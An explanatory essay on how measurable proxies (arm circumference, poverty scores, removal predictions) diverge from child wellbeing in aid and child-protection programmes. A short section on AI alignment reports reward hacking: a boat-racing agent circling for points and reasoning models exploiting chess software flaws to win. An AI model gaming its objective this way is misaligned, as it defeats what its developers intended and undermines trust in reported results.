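# Optimizing for a measurable proxy when the real goal is a child's wellbeing

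## How programmes for children come to depend on scores

Governments and charities run programmes that give children food, medical treatment, cash or health insurance. Most of these programmes have money for only some of the children who might benefit, so somebody has to decide which ones get help. In a large programme, this is often a health worker or clerk who has never met the child and has only a few minutes. The programme's *goal* is the child's wellbeing, meaning that the child survives, grows and has enough to eat. Nobody can measure this directly, so staff use a *proxy*, something they can measure and expect to vary with the goal, such as the circumference of an arm, the material of a roof or an income on file at the tax office.

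The usual argument for selecting recipients is that a fixed sum lowers poverty more if it goes to the poor than if a government spreads it over everybody. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) make this argument in their World Bank review, *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, but add that finding the poor is hard and costs money, so a programme gets only part of that gain. Some officials also like selecting by score because anyone can repeat the calculation and local politicians have less room to favour their friends. Others object to the formulas because of their statistical errors and because families cannot see how they work. Both sides have a point, and whether the formulas are worth using depends largely on how large the errors are.

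### Tapes, formulas and databases

Feeding programmes for acutely malnourished children use body measurements to decide whom to treat. A health worker measures around the middle of the child's upper arm with a tape to get the *mid-upper-arm circumference* (MUAC). With a scale and a height board, the worker can also find the *weight-for-height score* (WHZ), the number of standard deviations between the child's weight and the reference median for that height. A 2023 briefing note by UNICEF and the World Health Organization (WHO) on children aged 6 to 59 months lists both measures, along with swelling from malnutrition, as grounds for admitting a child and for ending treatment. Staff also consider medical problems and appetite. During treatment, they use the child's weight to decide how much therapeutic food to prescribe and to help judge whether the child is improving. The *WHO guideline on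 the prevention and management of wasting* (2023) counts a child of this age as recovered when WHZ is at least −2 and MUAC is at least 125 millimetres on two consecutive outpatient visits.

Cash programmes for poor families more often select by a poverty score. Where most people earn formal wages, an agency can run a *means test*, which compares a household's income or assets with a limit, often after checking them against independent records. Where most work is informal, few such records exist, so many agencies use a *proxy means test*, a formula that estimates a household's consumption from visible traits such as housing and assets. Statisticians fit the formula to a survey that recorded consumption for a sample of households, and the agency applies it to everyone who registers. A child enters the formula only as a member of a household. The method developed in Latin America, in countries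 with high inequality and capable administrations, but Grosh and colleagues find that its use has spread far beyond such countries.

Other agencies use software to check eligibility. It looks the family up in government registers, which may cover births and identity, wages, social security contributions, land and cars, and compares the entries with the rules of the benefit. Sometimes the result is only match or no match. A family whose records disagree may have to send in documents, or may lose the benefit. Grosh and colleagues favour connecting registers in this way, as long as governments protect the data. They also warn that when several programmes rely on one registry, a failure in it affects them all. A child could then lose food, insurance and cash because of one wrong entry.

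### From the goal to the decision

The steps are much the same whether staff measure a child with a tape or query a database. Designers start from a goal and pick a proxy for it. Staff or software then turn the proxy into a *score*, the number for one particular child or household, and compare it with a *cut-off*, the value that determines whether the programme gives or refuses help. In a feeding programme, the goal is a child out of danger and the proxy is arm circumference. If the exit cut-off is 125 millimetres, a child who measures 124 stays in treatment. A poverty score adds another layer because it uses household consumption as a proxy for the child's wellbeing and estimates that consumption from things like the roof and the radio.

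The designers may have chosen the wrong quantity to predict. A household can consume enough in total while one child in it goes without. Better data would not fix this error, because even a formula that predicted household consumption perfectly would miss that child.

Measurement error is a separate problem, and better instruments do reduce it. A programme may measure the right quantity but get the wrong value. For example, a worker may pull the measuring tape too tight, a formula that suits ordinary families may misjudge an unusual one, or a register may still list a wage that has stopped. Such errors may cancel out in a national average, but they can still put a child near the cut-off on the wrong side of it.

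People also respond to what a programme measures. If families know that an agency counts assets, some have a reason to leave an asset out of the interview. *Gaming* means changing the measured quantity without improving what it stands for. A clinic that feeds a child until the child's arm circumference passes 125 millimetres also changes the measured quantity, but this isn't gaming, because the child is better nourished.

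Scores also become a less reliable guide to children's wellbeing when managers or funders use them to judge staff. The same health worker often treats the child and takes the measurements. If the clinic's funding depends on how many children recover, the worker can raise the count by treating children well, by admitting children who were never very ill, or by reading the tape generously. A funder could not tell from the totals alone which had happened.

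Some children miss out for reasons other than these gaps. Grosh and colleagues describe delivery as a chain that begins with outreach and registration, and the eligibility decision comes later. A family that never heard of the programme has no score. Even allowances meant for every child miss some children this way.

### Two kinds of mistake

*Exclusion error* is the share of children in need who do not get help. *Inclusion error*, which has a different denominator, is the share of children in the programme who should not be getting help.

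Suppose 200 of 1,000 children are in need, and a programme selects 200 children by score, of whom 110 are in need. It misses 90 of the 200 children in need, so its exclusion error is 45 percent. Of the 200 children it helps, 90 are not in need, so its inclusion error is also 45 percent. The two errors are equal because the programme has as many places as there are children in need, so each place given to a child who is not in need leaves out one who is. This is a bad result for the 90 children missed, but a programme that chose 200 children at random would find only about 40 of those in need, and both of its errors would be about 80 percent.

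Suppose the programme keeps its score but moves the cut-off. The figures below for the other cut-offs are invented, but any score that ranks children sensibly will give the same pattern.

| Children selected | Of these, in need | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 65% | 30% |
| 200 | 110 | 45% | 45% |
| 400 | 160 | 20% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0% | 80% |

Widening the cut-off reaches more children in need but also admits more who are not. Going from 200 places to 400 adds 50 children in need and 150 others, so the programme pays for four places to reach each additional child in need. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a place costs and what happens to a child who goes without. It may be worthwhile for a treatment that keeps children alive. For cash benefits, Grosh and colleagues suggest making a programme a little larger than the group it is meant for,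 reasoning that the extra people are unlikely to be very wealthy. They think a much larger programme would be wasteful.

All of this assumes that the budget can grow to cover more people. If the budget fixes the number of places, the programme cannot widen its cut-off, so it can no longer reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Anyone wrongly included then uses money that could have helped someone in need, so, as Grosh and colleagues point out, reducing inclusion error is a way to reduce exclusion error. Some exclusion is also unavoidable. With 100 places for 200 children in need, even a perfect score would leave out half of them.

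The error rates also depend on whom the evaluator counts as being in need. Grosh and colleagues show this with an imaginary economy of ten people, four of them poor, and a programme with two places. If the places go to the third and fourth poorest, the inclusion error measured against the poverty line is zero and the exclusion error is 50 percent, the lowest possible with two places. Measured against the two poorest people, whom the programme was supposed to reach, both errors are 100 percent. The choice of target group also changes the results of real evaluations. For Brazil's school grant Bolsa Escola, the exclusion error falls from 74 percent when measured against a poverty line to 51 percent when measured against the programme's own rules on income and children's ages.

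The literature review *Evaluating the Targeting Effectiveness of Social Transfers* separates errors by eligibility from errors by poverty. An agency can apply its rule with no errors by eligibility and still miss many poor families because the rule is a bad proxy for poverty. Someone who reads that a programme has a 10 percent error needs to know which kind it is. Even the poverty figure measures the goal only indirectly, since evaluators usually take it from a household survey that records income or consumption and has mistakes of its own.

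The Church of Sweden published a study of programmes and registries aimed at the poorest quarter or less of their intended category. The best of them missed 44 percent of its intended recipients and the worst missed 97 percent, so the 45 percent in the example is close to the best result.

### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once the measure becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, he observed that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by somebody who wants to use it for control. Goodhart (2006) used the same words in an article on inflation in the euro area. McIntyre (2000) passes on the explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial asset. If a central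 bank tries to control one measure of money, banks can move business into forms that the measure leaves out. The statistical link then breaks, although it was real before anyone tried to use it for control.

The shorter version that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who built on the work of Keith Hoskin. It appeared in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 article about the audit of British universities. Strathern noticed that the auditors looked less at the students' education than at the institution's arrangements for providing it. Examination results were another example, because the more a good result is expected, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

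The American psychologist Donald Campbell was probably the first to describe this problem, in versions that date from 1969. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, schools in Texarkana, in the United States, paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores became worthless as a record of learning, and the children also lost teaching time. That second harm is often the more serious one for a children's programme, but it is missing from the shorter wording of the law.

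Campbell supported some uses of scores. He wanted programmes to admit applicants strictly by a quantified measure of need, because evaluators could then compare people just above and just below the cutoff to find out whether the programme worked.

Goodhart wrote "tend", so his law doesn't imply that every measure fails once someone uses it. Whether a measure fails depends largely on how easily people can change it without advancing the goal, and on *optimization pressure*, which is how hard a system selects or acts for high values of the proxy. A nurse who measures arms for an anonymous survey puts almost no pressure on the measurement, while a ministry that ranks its clinics by recovery rate and closes the lowest puts a great deal of pressure on that rate. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as people using a metric that can improve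 a system, but pushing it so far that further optimization is useless or harmful.

### Why AI researchers study the same problem

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, run into the same difficulty. A developer may want a model that is truthful, fair and helpful, but a training algorithm needs a mathematical function that assigns a number to each candidate model. The developer supplies a function as a stand-in for those qualities, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to improve that number. If the function omits something the developer cares about, nothing in the training protects it.

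*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) retells the standard example, an AI agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned reward at checkpoints along the course, and it learned to circle endlessly and collect those rewards without ever finishing the race. Circling earned more reward than racing did, and training favours whatever earns more. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models to beat a chess engine. Once the models had inferred that the engine was too strong, they often exploited flaws in the game software to register a win.

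The gaps that Maier and colleagues describe are fairly similar to those in a children's programme. The objective may differ from what the developer wanted, much as household consumption differs from a child's wellbeing. A model trained on a limited sample may also learn a pattern that holds only in that sample. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image model that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds, and a poverty formula fitted to a single survey has the same weakness. Finally, a system can change the world its data come from. A recommendation system alters what its users watch, and a poverty score can alter what families tell an interviewer.

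The comparison with AI training has limits. A training run makes a vast number of small adjustments, all to improve one score, so the optimization pressure can be extreme. In a feeding programme the pressure comes from parents, clerks and clinic managers, most of whom care about the child as well as the score. They find loopholes more slowly, and some will not use the ones they find. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can calculate beforehand the point at which further optimization starts to do harm, because nobody can write the developer's full intent as a formula. The staff of a children's programme cannot calculate that point either, but they can examine a sample of the children.

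## Stating the goal and choosing what to predict

A child who survives, grows and has enough to eat may still be frightened at home. An emergency feeding programme can leave that fear out of its goal because its job is to keep the child alive. A programme that investigates reports of abuse, or pays families to keep girls in school, needs a goal that covers more of the child's wellbeing. Its designers must choose what to predict or reward, and they can check that choice only against the goal.

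### What it means for a child to do well

Philosophers have mostly written about wellbeing with adults in mind. Some hold that a life goes well if it feels good, others that it goes well if people get what they want, and others that it depends on meeting certain needs. Raghavan and Alexandrova examined all three kinds of theory in *Toward a Theory of Child Well-Being* and found that none suits children as it stands. For example, a four-year-old's wants are a poor guide to how the child is doing, and a contented child who never learns to speak is not doing well.

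Raghavan and Alexandrova hold that any theory of child wellbeing must meet the non-reduction constraint, which requires that a child's wellbeing matter in itself as well as for the adult life it leads to. In their own theory, a child does well to the extent that she both develops the capacities, appropriate to her stage, that equip her for a successful adulthood in her environment and engages with the world as a child should, for instance with curiosity and a sense of security.

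Some philosophers would reject the constraint. Michael Slote argued in *Goods and Virtues* (1983) that the successes and misfortunes of childhood count for little in how well a life goes as a whole. On a view like that, childhood matters mainly as preparation for later life. This is hard to accept for a child with an illness that will kill her at ten. She has no adulthood to prepare for, yet it plainly matters whether she spends her years in pain or at play. Slote could reply that good days matter to her at the time without making her whole life go much better. That may be right, but a children's programme works with children during those years, so the quality of their days still matters to its goal.

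The dispute affects which data a programme should collect. Someone who sees childhood as preparation for adulthood will look at test scores, years of schooling or height for age, while someone who thinks it matters for itself will also want to know about fear, friendship and play. Three hours of extra tutoring every evening could improve the first set of measures and worsen the second. The two-part theory counts both but gives no way to weigh one against the other. It also depends heavily on what "successful" means. Where most girls marry at sixteen, a girl who can run a household at that age is in one sense well equipped for her environment, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as successful.

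### What surveys and files leave out

International bodies avoid much of this by choosing indicators that few people would dispute. UNICEF's *Child Well-Being in an Unpredictable World* (2025) uses six to compare rich countries: life satisfaction, adolescent suicide, child mortality, overweight, academic proficiency and social skills. The list covers both how children are faring now and how prepared they are for adulthood. It works well enough for tracking a country over time, and UNICEF reports significant declines in school performance, mental wellbeing and physical health in some of the richest countries since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

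Such an index can't be used to assess an individual child. A suicide rate describes a population, and researchers measure life satisfaction by surveying samples of adolescents, so a clerk handling a family's application has no figure to look up for that family's child. The indicators also don't fully state the goal. The framework in the OECD's *Measuring What Matters for Child Well-being and Policies* emphasizes children's relationships and their own views, but the OECD itself calls it "aspirational". Butler, Cruce and colleagues argue that existing measures of child wellbeing are largely atheoretical, since they combine positive and negative outcomes without a theory of how they are related.

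Agencies' data on individual children mostly records contact with services, such as a birth registration, a school enrolment or a hospital visit. No routine dataset records whether a toddler feels safe with the adults at home, how a household divides its food among the children, or whether a child has any time to play. Records of abuse are particularly incomplete. In *Better Together?*, a study of child protection in Colorado, Grimon and Mills (2025) note that many incidents never reach the authorities, that children often recall maltreatment poorly or selectively, and that hospital diagnosis codes for maltreatment badly underestimate it.

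### The worst off, the most at risk and the most helped

After the designers choose one outcome, such as whether the child survives the next year, they still have to decide which children to help first. A programme can prioritise the child who is worst off today, the child most likely to die, or the child whose chances it improves most. These can be different children, though officials often talk as if they were the same. The invented figures below describe three children who might receive food and basic medicine.

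| Child | Risk of death without help | Risk of death with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungriest today, in a family that will share out whatever food it gets | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| Serious heart defect | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
| Recently ill and losing weight fast | 15% | 3% | 12 points |

With places for 100 children, the programme would prevent about 12 deaths if it chose children like the one losing weight, two if it chose children like the hungriest, and one if it chose those with heart defects. Yet any accurate ranking by risk would put the children with heart defects first.

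If *p*₀ is a child's risk without help and *p*₁ the risk with it, the benefit is *p*₀ − *p*₁. A risk model estimates *p*₀ at best, and often not even that, because past records reflect whatever help children received. If clinics already treat children who are losing weight, and treatment works, the recorded death rate for these children will be about 3 percent. A model trained on those records will rate such children as safe, and a programme that relies on it may stop treating them.

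Benefit is harder to estimate because nobody sees the same child both with and without help. Researchers need a randomized trial or some other comparison between similar children, and usually a large one if they want to know which kinds of children gain most. This is a good practical reason to rank by need or risk instead. Ranking by benefit can also be unfair, because a child's benefit depends on what the programme offers. Food does little for the child with a heart defect, but surgery might do a great deal, so a low estimated benefit from food would be a poor reason to send that child home without a referral.

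Need and benefit also conflict in real data. In western Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly made one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor rural households, in a randomized trial covering 653 villages. Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues (2017), in *GE Effects of Cash Transfers*, set out in advance how they would test whether choosing the most deprived households gives the highest impact per dollar. They later used generalized random forests, a machine learning method that repeatedly compares treated and untreated households with similar traits, to estimate how much each kind of household gains. This let them build one proxy means test that ranked households by deprivation and another that ranked them by expected gain.

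The two rankings differed enough to matter. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) concludes that choosing by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The 2022 working paper made the stronger claim that choosing this way was generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner.

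Economists often represent such preferences by assuming that an extra dollar for a household that consumes *c* is worth 1/*c*^ρ, where a larger ρ means more concern for the poor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one household consumes 100 a month and would gain 10 from a transfer, while another consumes 200 and would gain 30. Treating the gains as small, the poorer household comes first only if 2^ρ is greater than 3, so ρ must be above about 1.6. Under the common assumption that ρ is 1, the transfer goes to the better-off household. The answer depends on both the size of the gains and a moral judgement that no dataset supplies.

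In the Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly had already restricted the payments to poor households, so the choice was between very poor families and slightly less poor ones. The result gives no reason to send cash to the rich. The trial also measured gains for whole households, not for individual children. Haushofer and colleagues found that simpler prediction models, such as ordinary regression, could lead a planner to different conclusions from the same trial. A ministry without a large experiment and fairly advanced statistics probably can't rank families by benefit with any confidence, but it can still run smaller trials to check that the families it ranks highest gain something.

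### Health cost in place of health

To rank people by risk, a designer needs recorded examples of the bad outcome. The recorded outcome that the designer trains a model to predict is the model's *label*. If the records don't include the outcome the designer cares about, the label has to be a proxy.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Sicker patients generally cost more, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access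 to care. At the score where the programme enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual cost would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a separate record of illness. They then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Changing the label from cost to the number of active chronic conditions raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14 to 27 percent, without adding race to the model or removing it.

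### Predicting removal from home

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which calls about children to investigate. State law already requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, so the tool affects the other calls, which mostly allege neglect. It draws on county records, including those on past child welfare cases, jail and juvenile probation. The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, which is the highest score for any child in the household. According to the developers' report on the second version, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), staff investigate by default when the score is above 17 and there is a child aged 16 or younger, unless a supervisor overrides the default in writing. About 24 percent of calls met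 both conditions.

The label is a court's decision to remove the child from home within two years. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the tool, accurately describes the score as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the page that introduces the model to the public, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". That wording replaces the label with the goal, and the two differ because a child can suffer for years without being removed, and courts may remove children who would have been safe with their parents.

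The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, and showed staff whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped this second prediction because repeated calls could come from a custody dispute, because racial disparities were greatest at the reporting stage, and because the re-report score added nothing to the removal score when they compared both with hospital injuries. This was careful work, and removal is probably the better label, but it is still an action the authorities take.

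A 2018 letter in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette made this point early, objecting that the tool "doesn't predict child abuse". The American Civil Liberties Union's audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, adds that the label and the tool can reinforce each other. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to a removal, and the removal then looks like evidence that the score was right. The audit also found that the county's household rule put 33 percent of Black households in the high-risk group, compared with 20 percent of other households. The gap alone doesn't show that the tool is biased, because the children may have faced different dangers. But removals can't show whether it is biased either, because bias may have affected them too.

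Another criticism, from *AI Mismatches* (2025), is that the tool predicts whether a child may later be placed in foster care, while staff are trying to work out whether the child is safe now. The paper contrasts the tool with Hello Baby, the county's model for finding families with newborns who might benefit most from support. Mistakes in Hello Baby do less harm because the model leads to an offer of help. But Hello Baby also predicts risk, and the families at highest risk may not be the ones whom support would help most.

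Vaithianathan and colleagues call it a valid concern that a model like theirs may predict how the system responds instead of the danger to the child. To address it, they linked the scores to records from the hospital that most children in the county use. After a high-risk call, the odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high as after other calls. For injuries that suggest abuse, the ratio was 1.46. The score is therefore related to harm recorded outside the agency's own files, although the link is weaker for Black children, whose ratio for injuries was 1.41, against 1.89 for other children. They also checked cancer, which neglect should not cause, and found no strong link for all children together. But among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk call, and the confidence interval excluded 1. Part of the link with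 injuries may therefore reflect something other than maltreatment.

In the newest evaluation of the tool, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) again use removals as an outcome. They studied about 80,000 calls from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate calls about Black children than calls about White children, and introducing it cut that gap by 3.3 points. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half, though that estimate is less certain. The researchers also say that children's welfare improved, because staff missed fewer serious cases. They count a case as missed if staff decided against investigating and the child entered foster care within six months. Such cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of calls about White children and from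 3.0 to 2.7 percent of calls about Black children.

This measure assumes that courts remove children only when somebody has mistreated them. Rittenhouse and colleagues concede in an endnote that this is not always so, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts get it wrong. That argument is reasonable for a comparison over time, but it does not show that removal was the right thing to predict, and two of the three authors disclose that the county hired them to build the tool. The tool also predicts an outcome that the county wanted to reduce. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, list fewer removals among the improvements the county hoped for. If a high score leads to a visit, and the visit brings help that lets the child stay safely at home, the county has achieved its goal, but the data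 show a high-risk child who was not removed.

Better evidence comes from Colorado, where a county tested a similar score, also trained on removals. In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills randomized whether staff could see the score, and measured the results using hospital records the model had not used. Children whose cases staff discussed with the score visible had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was statistically significant.

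Staff with access to the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Many of those children already had open cases or recent investigations, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave staff a quick summary of the family's history, which left them freer to think about the current allegation and whether a visit would help. Their simulations indicate that investigating by score alone would probably have done worse. The risk score helped children here, but staff still had to judge whether a visit would benefit them.

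There is also some evidence on Allegheny's default rule, which relies more heavily on the score. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children just above and just below a cut-off for default investigation, the kind of comparison that Campbell recommended. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two months. Investigations also made parents more likely to go to jail. The study estimates benefit directly, which is rare in this field, but only for children near the cut-off and over a short period. It can't show whether a child who scores 20 gains more from a visit than a child who scores 12.

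### Paying for school attendance in Malawi

Cash programmes often use school attendance as a proxy and pay families only if their children attend. *Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) tested this requirement in the Zomba district of Malawi, among girls and young women aged 13 to 22 who had never married and were in school at the start. The study randomized by area. In some areas, families received monthly payments only if the girl attended at least 80 percent of school days. In others, they received the money regardless of her attendance, and a control group received nothing. Parents got between $4 and $10 a month, and the girl got between $1 and $5.

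The condition improved schooling, as its supporters expect. After two years, unconditional cash had reduced dropout only 43 percent as much as conditional cash had. Girls with the condition also scored higher on English reading tests. Someone evaluating the programs on schooling alone would have recommended the condition.

Unconditional cash, however, did more to reduce marriage and pregnancy. Girls who received it were 44 percent less likely than the control group to have married by the end of the two years, and 27 percent less likely to have been pregnant. Conditional cash had little effect on either. The whole difference between the two kinds of payment came from girls who dropped out of school. They could afford to delay marriage if they kept the money, but under the condition they lost it when marriage may have been their main alternative means of support.

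Which payment was better depends on what the programme was for. Attendance is a reasonable proxy for a girl's prospects while she is in school, but making payment conditional on it withdrew help from girls who stopped attending, just when their prospects had become worse. But the advantage of unconditional cash did not last. *When the Money Runs Out* (2019) found that the effects on marriage and pregnancy faded soon after the payments ended. The programme had also offered conditional cash to a separate group of girls who had left school before the trial began. Many of them returned to school, and years later they had more schooling and had given birth to fewer children.

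## Choosing a body measurement

Few people dispute the purpose of an emergency feeding programme, but nutrition specialists have argued for years about which measurement to use in deciding who gets the food. They disagree because the two main measurements identify largely different children.

### Taking and scoring the measurements

To measure arm circumference, the worker wraps a tape around the left arm and reads it to the nearest millimetre, or just checks which coloured band the reading falls in. Programmes apply the same cut-off to every child from 6 to 59 months, although arms get thicker with age.

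WHZ takes more work. The worker weighs the child, usually to the nearest 100 grams, and measures length lying down for a child under two or height standing up for an older one. The worker then looks up the WHO growth standards for a child of that sex and height. In an invented example, the median weight is 10 kilograms and the standard deviation is 0.8 kilograms. A child who weighs 7.5 kilograms is 2.5 kilograms below the median, which gives a WHZ of about −3.1. If the worker forgets to subtract 175 grams for light clothing, the score comes out at about −2.9.

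Height-for-age compares a child's height with the median for children of the same age and sex. A child whose height-for-age score is below −2 is *stunted*. Staff need to know the child's age, which they may have to work out from a calendar of local seasons and events if the family has no birth certificate.

WHO counts a child of 6 to 59 months as severely acutely malnourished if the arm measures less than 115 millimetres around, WHZ is below −3, or the child has *nutritional oedema*, swelling from fluid. To check for oedema, the worker presses a thumb into the top of each foot and looks for a dent that stays. Without oedema, an arm measurement from 115 to just under 125 millimetres, or a WHZ from −3 to just under −2, counts as moderate malnutrition. The 0.2 points that clothing adds in the example above would therefore move a child from the severe group to the moderate one.

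### One diagnosis, two groups of children

The tape and the WHZ table are both supposed to detect dangerous thinness, but they disagree on most severe cases. Guesdon, Faruqi and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-upper arm circumference only protocol in Pakistan*, cite an analysis of more than 1,800 surveys from 47 countries in which only 16.5 percent of severe cases met both criteria. Another 47.3 percent had a low WHZ but an arm of 115 millimetres or more, and the remaining 36 percent or so had a thin arm but not a low WHZ. Leidman, Couture and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance between estimates of acute malnutrition*, analysed 882 surveys from 41 countries using the milder cut-offs and also report that the two measures identify different children.

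The split also varies widely from place to place. *Severe acute malnutrition and mortality in children in the community* (Schwinger, Golden and colleagues, 2019) pooled three older studies from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and Nepal. In the pooled data, a programme that used only the tape would have missed 13 percent of severe cases. In the Pakistani district that Guesdon and colleagues studied, it missed 80 percent of severe cases in the community.

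Age explains part of this. A two-year-old with an arm circumference of 114 millimetres is much thinner for its age than a seven-month-old with the same measurement, so a fixed cut-off mostly finds the youngest children. Among severe cases over 24 months in the Pakistani communities, 94 percent had a low WHZ but an arm circumference above the cut-off. Some supporters of the tape also blame long legs, which make a child light for its height. Grellety and Golden (2018), in *Severely malnourished children with a low weight-for-height have a higher mortality*, reply that leg length is at most a minor factor and suggest differences in body build instead. They admit that nobody can satisfactorily explain the differences between countries.

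### The case for using only the tape

The practical argument for measuring mid-upper arm circumference is strong. A tape costs very little, community workers learn to use it quickly, and mothers can measure their own children. *Using Mid-Upper Arm Circumference to End Treatment of Severe Acute Malnutrition* (Dale, Myatt and colleagues, 2013) reported that most primary clinics in poor countries had no height board.

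Using the same measure for referral and admission also saves families wasted journeys. If a village worker refers children because of thin arms but the clinic admits by WHZ, the clinic will turn many of them away. In northern Burkina Faso, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) used the tape and a check for oedema for both screening and admission. Goossens, Bekele and colleagues (2012), in *Mid-Upper Arm Circumference Based Nutrition Programming*, report that mothers were more willing to come because they knew the clinic wouldn't refuse a child identified in the village. Of the 24,792 children admitted by arm circumference, 89 percent recovered and 1 percent died.

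Supporters also claim that arm circumference predicts death better than WHZ does. This claim rests mainly on studies that follow all the children in an area and compare how well each measure ranks those who later died above those who survived. The tape often does well in these studies, partly because it identifies more of the younger children, who die more often. Goossens and colleagues regard this as a benefit, and they have a point if the goal is to prevent deaths. But a good ranking across a whole population doesn't show that the children a tape-only programme turns away are safe. According to Grellety and Golden, the nutrition researcher André Briend and colleagues go further and contend that children with a low WHZ alone are relatively healthy.

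MSF tried to reduce the problem by raising its admission limit to 118 millimetres. Nearly half of the children it admitted had readings of 116 or 118, and among those with a recorded height, just over half had a WHZ below −3. MSF also had to treat 4,613 extra patients who met neither WHO cut-off, though these children gained weight well too. The same approach would have helped much less in Pakistan, where even a limit of 125 would have missed the 62 percent of severe cases in the community whose arms measured 125 millimetres or more.

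We can roughly calculate when the tape's simplicity makes up for the children it misses. Suppose a tape-only programme finds a share *s* of the severe cases in the villages it reaches, while a programme that uses both measures finds all of them but reaches fewer villages. If every case is equally urgent, the tape finds more children overall only if it reaches more than 1/*s* times as many villages. That is about 1.15 times as many with the 87 percent that Schwinger and colleagues' data imply, which seems easy, but five times as many with the 20 percent from Pakistan.

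### Who is more likely to die

The calculation assumed that a child with a low WHZ is in as much danger as a child with a thin arm. To check this, researchers compare deaths among children with a thin arm alone, a low WHZ alone, and both.

The most relevant data come from untreated children, because the measurement should identify those who would die without treatment. Schwinger and colleagues' three studies followed 15,060 such children at various times between 1983 and 1992, and 749 died. Compared with children who were normal on both measures, the death rate was about 4.1 times as high in children with only a thin arm, 3.7 times in those with only a low WHZ, and 8.3 times in those with both. Only 17 deaths occurred in the group with only a low WHZ, so the confidence interval for its ratio runs from 2.4 to 5.7. The data are also old and do not include oedema. Even so, the low end of that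 interval is more than double the normal death rate, so children with only a low WHZ should not be considered healthy.

Grellety and Golden examined many more deaths, but only among children already in treatment. The records they used covered 76,887 severely malnourished children in 18 African countries, of whom 3,588 died. *Diagnostic criteria for severe acute malnutrition and fatal outcomes in children* (Grellety, Simons and colleagues, 2025) has newer data on 12,771 children admitted in 2022 to two MSF inpatient facilities in Katsina, in north-western Nigeria.

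| Study and setting | Thin arm only | Low WHZ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinger and colleagues, untreated, deaths per 10,000 children per day | 3.55 | 4.13 | 9.60 |
| Grellety and Golden, supplementary feeding, share who died | 0.46% | 0.44% | 1.15% |
| Grellety and Golden, outpatients, share who died | 1.15% | 2.77% | 4.74% |
| Grellety and Golden, inpatients, share who died | 2.77% | 4.01% | 9.34% |
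| Grellety and colleagues, Nigerian inpatients, share who died | 2.9% | 6.4% | 8.2% |

The treated groups in the table exclude children with oedema. In every row, children with both a low WHZ and a thin arm died most often, and those with only a low WHZ died about as often as those with only a thin arm, or more often.

Part of the gap in Grellety and Golden's headline comparison reflects where the children were treated. Across all their programmes, 2.01 percent of children with only a low WHZ died, against 0.78 percent of those with only a thin arm. But 79 percent of the thin-arm children were in supplementary feeding centres, which treated milder cases and had few deaths, compared with 35 percent of the low-WHZ children. When Grellety and Golden compared children within the same region and type of programme, the odds of death were 1.37 times as high for the low-WHZ children, with a confidence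 interval from 0.99 to 1.90. In East Africa the thin-arm children had the higher odds of death, though the difference was not statistically significant.

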